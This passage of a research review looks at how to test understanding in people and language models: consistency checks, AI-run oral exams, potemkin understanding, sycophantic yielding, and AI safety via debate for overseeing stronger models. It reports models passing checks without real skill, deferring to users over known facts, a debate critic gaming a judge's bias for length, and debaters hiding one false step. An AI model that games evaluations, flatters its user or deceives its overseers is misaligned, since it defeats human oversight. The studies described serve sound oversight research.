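- Monotonicity: a forecast of how many people will have climbed Everest, for example, should not fall from one year to a later one.
- Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) should equal P(B given A) × P(A).

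They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. They then tried telling the models to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations | GPT-4 when told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
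| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The newer model was more consistent on every check, though only slightly on Bayes' rule. The instruction improved consistency on the negation check, which it described, but not on the others. This suggests that a model can learn to pass one consistency test without forming a more coherent view of the world.

These results don't show whether the inconsistent forecasts were also less accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used questions whose answers were already known and compared inconsistency with the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. The study applied ten checks to eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50 per cent to every question.

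The more inconsistent forecasters were generally less accurate. With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the question set and the inconsistency measure. Individual checks varied much more. The highest correlation was 0.92, for the check that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), on questions from forecasting websites. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions with the same measure, but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, where the forecasters that failed it more were slightly more accurate.

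The conditional rule may do well because it is hard to satisfy by being vague. A forecaster who says 50 per cent to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The CWS index would also catch this forecaster, since giving every question the same answer shows no discrimination.

In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer match between coherence and accuracy. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of movements in share prices, then ranked the models by incoherence and by Brier score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the newer models may have seen the actual prices in training, which would have improved their accuracy, but the result agrees with the earlier one.

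Better models may simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. If consistency itself made forecasts accurate, forcing a model to be consistent should improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that asks a model several logically related questions and adjusts the answers to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

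All of this evidence comes from questions that eventually had an answer. The closest equivalent for conceptual questions would be to compare models' ACCoRD scores with how well they grade arguments in LMCA. That would only show whether consistency is related to experts' opinions of arguments, and general ability could again explain a correlation.

### Why failing counts for more than passing

A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but consistency has many possible explanations. Suppose that 90 per cent of skilled reasoners would pass a consistency test, and so would 60 per cent of unskilled ones. If we start with even odds that someone is skilled, a pass should raise our confidence to 60 per cent, and a failure should lower it to 20 per cent. If the unskilled then train on the test until 90 per cent of them pass, we learn nothing about skill from either result.

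A forecaster can be consistent without skill by making the same error every time. Andrews and Sarkar point out that one who was certain that every share price would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly coherent. Simple rules also tend to produce consistent answers. A judge who refused bail to everybody, for example, would make no contradictory decisions. When Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 short descriptions of 1,560 suspects, it contradicted itself in only 5 per cent of cases, by denying bail and then granting it after they made the suspect's criminal record worse. They think it was much more consistent here than in forecasting because each description had only a few features, which makes a simple rule easy to apply.

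In philosophy, a memorised doctrine can have the same effect. Suppose a student has learned a utilitarian handbook by heart and answers every question about trolleys, taxes and animals from it. The answers will be very consistent, because the handbook was written to be, but they tell us little about whether the student could respond to a new objection to utilitarianism. A student who feels the pull of both utilitarianism and individual rights may contradict themselves more often while understanding the subject better.

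Counting contradictions is a poor way to rank thinkers, especially if they have answered different questions. By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, asking someone more questions can raise their incoherence but never lower it, so people who commit themselves on more subjects are easier to catch in a contradiction. Contradictions are more useful for finding answers that need another look. Most people who notice that they gave 30 per cent to a claim and 45 per cent to a stronger version of it will want to change a number, and their reasons for changing one rather than the other may be more informative than the mistake.

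Training on the test is the greater danger for AI systems, because developers can check consistency automatically and so use it as a training target. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary write new checks that it expects the model to fail. That would make the test harder to learn, but it would not catch the student with the handbook, whose answers really are consistent.

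### Asking a model the same question again

A language model usually has no memory of earlier conversations unless someone supplies it, so a researcher can ask the same question a thousand times in separate sessions. This removes the problem that may have spoiled the first study of pilots. But repetition is also less informative with a model, because the researcher can control how much the answers vary.

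Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At the lowest temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. A CWS index calculated from those answers would be enormous because inconsistency would be close to zero, whatever the model was responding to. Averaging ten answers into a single mark would also raise the index, by about tenfold, though the marks would still depend on the same features of the essay. A model that gives longer essays higher marks will do so in every session, so a thousand sessions are more like repeated marking by one grader than marking by a thousand different graders.

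Repeating a question word for word mainly measures this randomness, which is often a small part of a model's inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues asked the same forecasting questions four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20 per cent of the strong violations in the paraphrase test. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They asked it whether a label was correct for a passage and, separately, whether the label was incorrect. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeats would produce.

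The same study shows that a model may not have a single answer to repeat. Li and colleagues obtained probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in two ways. The sums of the pairs differed from 1 by 0.293 on average when they calculated the probabilities from how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", and by 0.122 when they asked the model to state them. Human forecasters' stated numbers may also differ from the odds they would bet at, but nobody can directly measure a person's probability of saying "yes".

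A useful repeat test of a model changes something that should not matter, such as the wording or the surrounding text. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant details to a question about share prices could increase incoherence tenfold. A researcher could also pad an essay with repetition and see whether its mark goes up, which would show that the judge rewards length.

The researcher also has to decide which of a model's many answers to grade. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed across repeated tries and related versions. Some drop is expected, since four independent tries, each with a 97 per cent chance of success, will all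 succeed only about 89 per cent of the time. Picking the best of several answers shows what a model can do, but someone who asks for advice once may not get that answer.

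## What does questioning reveal that a finished text hides?

A finished essay doesn't show how its writer would handle a question it leaves out. The writer chose which points to raise, could omit anything difficult, and may have taken the whole text from someone else. When a questioner chooses the points instead, the speaker has to answer unforeseen questions using whatever they understand. The questions have to vary, because asking a model the same one a thousand times shows only how consistent its answer is.

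Suppose a student has memorised good answers to 20 of the 200 questions an examiner might ask. An essay on any of the 20 will look excellent. But if the examiner picks three of the 200 at random, the chance that the student has prepared all three is less than 1 in 1,000. The examiner loses this advantage if the student can guess the questions, or if the questions are so general that one prepared speech answers several of them.

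### From Socrates to the viva voce

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus accepts that justice means telling the truth and paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you weapons while sane and wants them back after going mad. Cephalus agrees that you shouldn't return them, so the definition fails by his own standards. Socrates can show this without knowing what justice is, because he only needs two of Cephalus's answers to conflict, and he can choose the second question after hearing the first answer.

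Later in the dialogue, Adeimantus complains about Socrates' questioning. He says that people who are not used to it go slightly astray at each question until they are cornered like weak players in a board game, but they are no more convinced than before. Losing an argument to Socrates may only show that Socrates was better at arguing.

Universities have held oral exams since medieval times, according to *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, and doctoral candidates still defend their theses in person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation. A critic had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of its own thoughts and feelings. Turing replied that examiners already use an oral exam, or viva voce, to find out whether someone understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

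Turing imagined an examiner questioning the author of a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the author answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the author replies that nobody wants that comparison. The second question is the better test because an author who knew only a rule about metre could answer the first but not the second.

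### How far examiners agree

Most research on the reliability of oral exams comes from medical education. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* lists low agreement between examiners among the weaknesses of the traditional viva. In a structured viva, examiners ask set questions and mark against set criteria. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a 2026 systematic review, reports kappas between examiners of 0.47 to 0.82 for these exams, well above the average for journal referees. It took six to ten cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80. But *Enhancing medical assessment strategies* (2025) found low consistency between examiners in both structured and traditional vivas.

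These figures are probably better than philosophy examiners would achieve, because many medical questions have known answers. Structure can also make the questions predictable, because if every candidate gets the same set, later candidates can learn it from earlier ones.

Meeting the candidate exposes examiners to biases that an anonymous script would prevent. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* mentions sympathy and antipathy, undue weight on first and last impressions, and the halo effect, in which one striking quality influences how examiners judge all the others. According to the medical physics guide, examiners also find it easier to pick out excellent candidates than to tell poor ones from average ones. NeurIPS reviewers had the opposite difficulty. The difference may arise because oral examiners help struggling candidates with hints, which a referee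 cannot do for a paper.

The 2026 review also found that oral scores had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.74 with written exams or practical clinical tests. It takes this as a sign that oral exams assess distinct skills, such as clinical reasoning. But unreliable exams correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing. If two exams test exactly the same skill, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 and unrelated errors, their expected correlation is

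√(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

So a modest correlation is weak evidence that the oral exam reveals anything new.

### Oral exams conducted by AI

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes students at New York University who handed in good project analyses but often could not explain a single decision in them. Language models have made oral exams much cheaper to run. In this study, a voice agent examined two classes, of 36 and 37 students, on their own projects and on a case from the course. Three language models then graded each transcript separately, read one another's grades and reasons, and graded it again.

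In the first round, all three models gave the same score on 29 per cent of ratings for the first class and 49 per cent for the second. After they read one another's reasons, those figures rose to 74 and 86 per cent. The later figures are less impressive because by then the models had seen each other's marks. Ipeirotis and Rizakos report that the models cited passages from the transcripts when they changed a score. They think this looks more like reasoning than drift, but can't rule out drift.

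The agent also asked questions badly. In the first class, 31 per cent of its question turns contained two or more separate questions, and it interrupted students who paused to think for five seconds. When told to pick one of eight cases at random, it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. After the researchers removed that case, it favoured another, choosing it in 14 of the next 22. Students who compared notes could have guessed their case in advance. For the second class, the researchers chose cases with a random number generated by ordinary code.

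Students may also do badly for reasons unrelated to understanding. Among survey respondents, 83 per cent in the first class and 63 per cent in the second found the exam more stressful than a written one. One student wrote that the difficulty was sometimes in putting thoughts into English under pressure rather than in knowing the material.

In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) gave a typed exam to 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The students could use AI to write their programs. They then answered three questions about particular lines of their own code, in a recorded room and at a computer with no access to other software. The examining model made each question harder or easier depending on the previous answer. A second model graded the transcript without direct access to the program, and a third graded the program without seeing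 the transcript.

On the main exercise, the two grades had a correlation of −0.07, so the quality of a student's code did not predict how well the student could explain it. Students' exam scores did correlate with their average grade in their other courses across the degree (0.42). On the other two exercises, where automatic tests also graded the programs, almost everyone scored at least 90 out of 100.

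This is good evidence that questioning picked up something the finished program hid, but less clear evidence that what it picked up was understanding. Degree grades and scores on a 16-minute typed exam both depend partly on writing clearly under time pressure. The code grades were also bunched together, which tends to keep correlations low. Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared their exam scores with human examiners' judgments.

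### Confidence before and after explaining

People can sincerely believe they understand something until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments, published in 2002, in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

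People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, of facts such as national capitals, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. This suggests that explanations are especially easy to overrate, not just that any difficult test might lower people's confidence. One possible reason, given in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works.

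The experiments measured confidence, and people whose confidence falls may understand just as much as before. "Do you understand this?" is a poor question for an examiner to ask, even if the candidate is honest, because a student who has read an AI-written essay three times may sincerely answer yes without understanding the essay. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that the illusion may grow as information becomes easier to get, because people can mistake information they could get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

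### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades with physicists who study gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. He could not do the calculations or help build a detector, but he thought years of conversation had given him what he calls interactional expertise, a command of the field's language good enough to make reasonable technical judgments.

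Collins tested this in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). One gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine more read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two picked him as the real physicist.

In 2015, worried that his knowledge had faded, Collins answered eight new questions. So did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored the answers without knowing who had written them. Each answer received 1 to 4 points, so the maximum total was 32.

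| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists clearly separated Collins and their own colleagues from everyone else. The social scientists in the last column gave everybody about the same mark. Two physicists from other specialities later marked the answers, and on average they gave Collins's answers no higher marks than the social scientists' answers. The groups were tiny, but the results suggest that a judge must know the field to expose an imitator, even with good questions. That is a problem for anyone questioning a system with more expertise than they have,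 and one reason researchers have tried having two models argue before a judge.

Collins insists that the first test demonstrated real understanding, though someone might object that it let an impostor through. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) gives his view some support. Judges could tell a group's full members from people who were not well versed in its language, but not from people who were. Still, questions about physics test only what a person can put into words. Such a test leaves out much of an experimenter's skill but less of a philosopher's.

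Collins's knowledge also depended on staying in contact with the field. When he marked the 2015 answers, he was sure the physicists were wrong about why a detector should be underground. His own answer had been correct a decade earlier, but the accepted answer had since changed.

### Passing as an opponent

*ideological turing tests* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's proposal for a similar test of political views. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal academics in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. If they couldn't pick him out, that would suggest he understood their ideology.

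Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tried a written version. They recruited 600 people with opposing views on veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines, and asked each for three reasons for their own position and three for the other side's. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitated reason passed if people who held the view agreed with it about as much as with their own side's average reason, or more. About 54 per cent of imitated reasons passed on vaccines, 64 per cent on Brexit and 71 per cent on veganism.

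Brand and colleagues had edited the reasons first. One participant wrote that vaccine opponents were "idiots" who thought they would become magnetic, and the researchers rewrote this as a plain first-person statement. This editing keeps the content of a reason but hides the contempt that might have exposed the writer.

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports an American study in which 902 people each wrote a statement of at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half of them had to pretend. Another 746 people tried to tell the real statements from the fake ones and did no better than chance, even when the statements supposedly came from their own party. A statistical program got about 70 per cent right, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

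Imitators aren't always convincing. *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* describes a 1972 study in which hawks and doves wrote statements to represent each side. When hawks read 40 pro-hawk statements by doves, they turned down 16 for being too extreme, but they also turned down 11 of the 40 by fellow hawks. Doves turned down 9 of the hawks' 40 attempts and 8 of the 40 from their own side.

None of these studies included Caplan's hour of questions. They show that people know their opponents' usual arguments, which anyone who follows the news can repeat in 100 words, but not whether the writers could have defended those arguments against an objection. The American researchers accept that readers might have caught more fakes if they could have talked to the writers, but add that questioning might make everyone look suspicious.

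Being unable to ask questions matters even more with language models, because they learn by predicting text from every side of such disputes. A model's convincing statement of a view is therefore little evidence that it can reason about that view. Readers in the Dennett experiment could not ask follow-up questions either.

### Changed cases and misapplied concepts

A good follow-up question for a model changes the case, for example by replacing the people in the trolley problem with shop mannequins. It helps to write down how each change should affect the verdict before asking, because a fluent answer can make almost any verdict seem reasonable.

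In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why success on a few questions may be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so an examiner can learn a lot from the definition alone.

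Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions a keystone if only people who have understood the concept get all of them right. In symbols, let f* be the correct interpretation of the concept, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S can serve as a keystone if, for every f in F,

f agrees with f* on every question in S ⇒ f = f*

The guarantee covers only interpretations in F. If a model's interpretation is one that no person has, the model may answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages in the Potemkin story.

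To look for it, they asked seven models, none newer than early 2025, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 |
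| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the first figure so that guessing would score 1, which means the models got about 28 per cent of those questions wrong. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

The study had no human comparison group. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but many teachers have met a student who can define the sunk cost fallacy and then fails to recognize an example of it. Some of the models' errors may also be disputable, because the examples for psychological bias were Reddit posts and experts had to decide which biases they showed. The failure rates are also weak evidence about today's models, which are much stronger.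 The study is still a good reason to ask for uses of a concept, not just its definition.

### The Counterexample Game

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models challenge definitions with counterexamples, as Socrates did with Cephalus. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, including "friend", "game" and "to lie". One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition to deal with it, and they repeated the process. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 10 rounds, and a mixture of three other models played for 50.

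Five people, the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples and accepted 32 per cent on average. Opus judged the same counterexamples and accepted 60 per cent. The people often disagreed with each other, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.38. But in 96 of the 108 cases where a person disagreed with Opus, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

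Some counterexamples convinced everyone. One model challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying it. Another argued that a later definition wrongly excluded children's make-believe with no fixed rules, but four of the five people denied that this was a game. Opus accepted the counterexample and appealed to the authority of developmental psychologists and game theorists.

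Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's accuracy ratings rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48 per cent to 9 per cent. The models were probably adding clauses to answer bad objections. Valid counterexamples would also become rarer if the definitions were improving, but their accuracy did not rise after the second round.

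This evidence has two weaknesses. The accuracy ratings came from a judge that accepted counterexamples much more readily than people did, and no human philosophers played 50 quick rounds for comparison.

The instructions may also have caused some of the trouble. Critics were asked to give a case that the definition got wrong, and repairers were asked to revise it. This put pressure on critics to invent a fault when they found none, and on repairers to accept bad objections. Researchers could test this by explicitly allowing critics to say that they found no counterexample and repairers to say that the definition should stand.

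### Yielding under pressure

A model may give up a sound answer just because a questioner seems unhappy with it. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. If a questioner treats every retraction as proof that the model never understood its original answer, hostile questions will measure deference instead of understanding.

Deference can also look like ignorance. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues told several models that the LIGO detector had found a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system.

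The models may not have known these facts, or they may have known them and written what the user wanted. A questioner could find out by asking, in a new session, how heavy a neutron star can be. If a model answers correctly, it had the knowledge and failed to use it.

One way to control for deference is to challenge good and bad answers in the same words. For example, if two models each answer 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, the questioner replies "I don't think that's right" to all 200 answers.

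| | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 |
| Model B | 24 of 30 | 56 of 70 |

When challenged, Model A mostly withdraws answers that are wrong. Model B withdraws 80 per cent of its answers whether they are right or wrong, so a withdrawal is no evidence that the answer was wrong. A questioner who challenged only the wrong answers could not tell the two models apart.

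Conceptual questions have no list of right answers, but a questioner can use objections that experts have rated, such as those in LMCA. A model defending the argument about Aunt Dahlia should accept the objection that the experts scored near 1 and resist the one they scored near 0. Using both kinds of objection also catches a model trained never to back down, which would pass any test that used only bad objections.

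A questioner can also push in opposite directions in separate sessions, saying in one that the model's assessment of an essay seems too harsh and in the other that the same assessment seems too kind. If the model revises its view to suit the questioner each time, its revisions are not evidence about the essay. This control is much harder to use on people because they would remember the first conversation.

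The questioner can remove the pressure by showing a model its own answer in a new session, without objecting to it. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for an example of a concept, then asked separately whether the example was correct. The models contradicted themselves at a rate of 0.22, on a scale where guessing would score 1. No one had challenged them, so deference to the questioner cannot explain these contradictions. A model that approves of everything could still do well on this check, so in a related test the researchers also had models write slightly incorrect answers, to see whether they would reject those answers.

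## Does a debate help a judge who knows less than the debaters?

A judge who knows too little to ask good questions could let a second expert ask them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed doing this with AI systems. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers could then use the verdicts to train systems that know more than the people supervising them. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

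### Following one line of argument

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge does not need to hear everything about both places, because Alice would have raised a more serious problem with Bali if she had known of one.

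A debate can save the judge a great deal of work. Suppose Alice lies about how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob asks her how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two answers have to add up to her false total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge just has to check that Alice's answers add up in each round and test whether the last number is prime.

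In theory, if both debaters played perfectly, a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE through a debate. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could only settle problems whose solutions are quick to check.

Outside mathematics, debate works only if three conditions hold. First, a debater must be able to expose a flaw in a few short steps. Second, the debaters must be about equally able, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using two copies of the same model is an easy way to arrange this. Third, the judge must be able to follow the exchange and decide the final point fairly. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether human judges would meet this condition, because people tend to judge an argument by whether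 they already believe its conclusion.

Their first experiment used a program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not change their values, and the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9 per cent of the time.

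### Judges who had not read the story

In early tests with written arguments, human debates in which each side had only one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater argued for a different one over three rounds. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

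| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

The design depended on the quotations. A program marked each one as verified if it matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues accept that without this check, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

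Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with language models as judges. When the answer was in an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters had no extra information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. A judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse after a debate.

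Much of the gain in the story experiment therefore probably came from debaters passing on evidence, rather than from judges assessing arguments better. That part of the gain may not carry over to philosophy, where the judge can usually read the whole argument and there is no hidden story to quote.

Debate beat the lone adviser on all nine sets, but Kenton and colleagues point out that an adviser told to argue for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. In cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, they found that judges were about equally likely to be convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers, though slightly worse at accepting right ones.

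### Judges with opinions of their own

In 2025, researchers began testing debate on claims people already disagreed about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had only supported exploratory research.

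| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lone adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Lone adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The lone adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Debate therefore beat the adviser by 15 points among mainstream judges and by 5 points among sceptics, and the difference among sceptics was not statistically significant.

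The larger gain in the 2026 experiment is less impressive than it looks, partly because the group started below chance. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, they would have been expected to improve to about 50 per cent. With 92 people, their final score of 57.6 per cent is also not clearly better than chance. Another group, who read the debates before discussing them with one another, also improved, from 52 to 63 per cent. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the discussion itself added nothing.

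Carro and colleagues had mixed results with language models as judges. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be due to chance. They also gave some judges a background belief, either true or false, and had them discuss each debate in panels of seven. In panels of copies of one model, outvoted judges gave up a right answer in 16.5 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 8.6 per cent. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, they gave up a right answer in 11.1 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 27.8 per cent. Copies of one model are poor independent judges, much like the disciples in Goldman's example.

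Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

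Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But the explanation suggests that anyone planning to grade essays by debate could first check whether the critic recognises bad arguments better than the judge does. For programs, they can check by running the code. For philosophy, they would need something like the critiques that Cooper and colleagues had experts rate.

### Do two persuasive debaters cancel out?

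In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded debate champions. A system that persuasive might also be able to win a debate while arguing for the wrong answer.

Experiments with a single adviser show that an adviser can persuade judges of something false. In the COVID-19 study, when an adviser argued for a false claim to judges who had started out right, about half of them changed their minds. True claims persuaded more often, winning over about three-quarters of the judges who had started out wrong, but a judge with one adviser cannot tell which kind of claim they are hearing. Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing, which made judges less accurate.

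Supporters of debate can reply that the judge hears two persuasive speakers, whose skills may cancel out. The rating system that Khan and colleagues borrowed from chess makes this more precise. If two equally skilled debaters argue, and having the right answer is worth an advantage of d points, then

P(the judge picks the right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The debaters' skill does not appear in the formula, because only the difference between their ratings matters. But if arguing for the truth gives no advantage, d is 0 and the judge is right half the time, however skilled the debaters are. If it gives an advantage of 200 points, the judge is right 76 per cent of the time.

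Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, so judges became more accurate. This is the best evidence for the reply, especially since making lone advisers more persuasive made judges less accurate. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues are weaker evidence. Every debater they tested did better when arguing for the right answer, but the advantage did not clearly grow with skill, and stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy only modestly.

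Two copies of the same model can still be unevenly matched if the judge has a bias that only one role can exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, rewarding it for convincing a weaker judge. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words largely fixed this. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer than when the researchers trained a model to convince it without a critic. But the limit kept critics from explaining complicated objections, and a philosopher may need more than 150 words to show what is wrong with an argument.

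### One false step in a million

Debate can also fail when both sides are equally able and the judge is fair. In the example about counting primes, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's answer was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debate in which Alice breaks her argument into many claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

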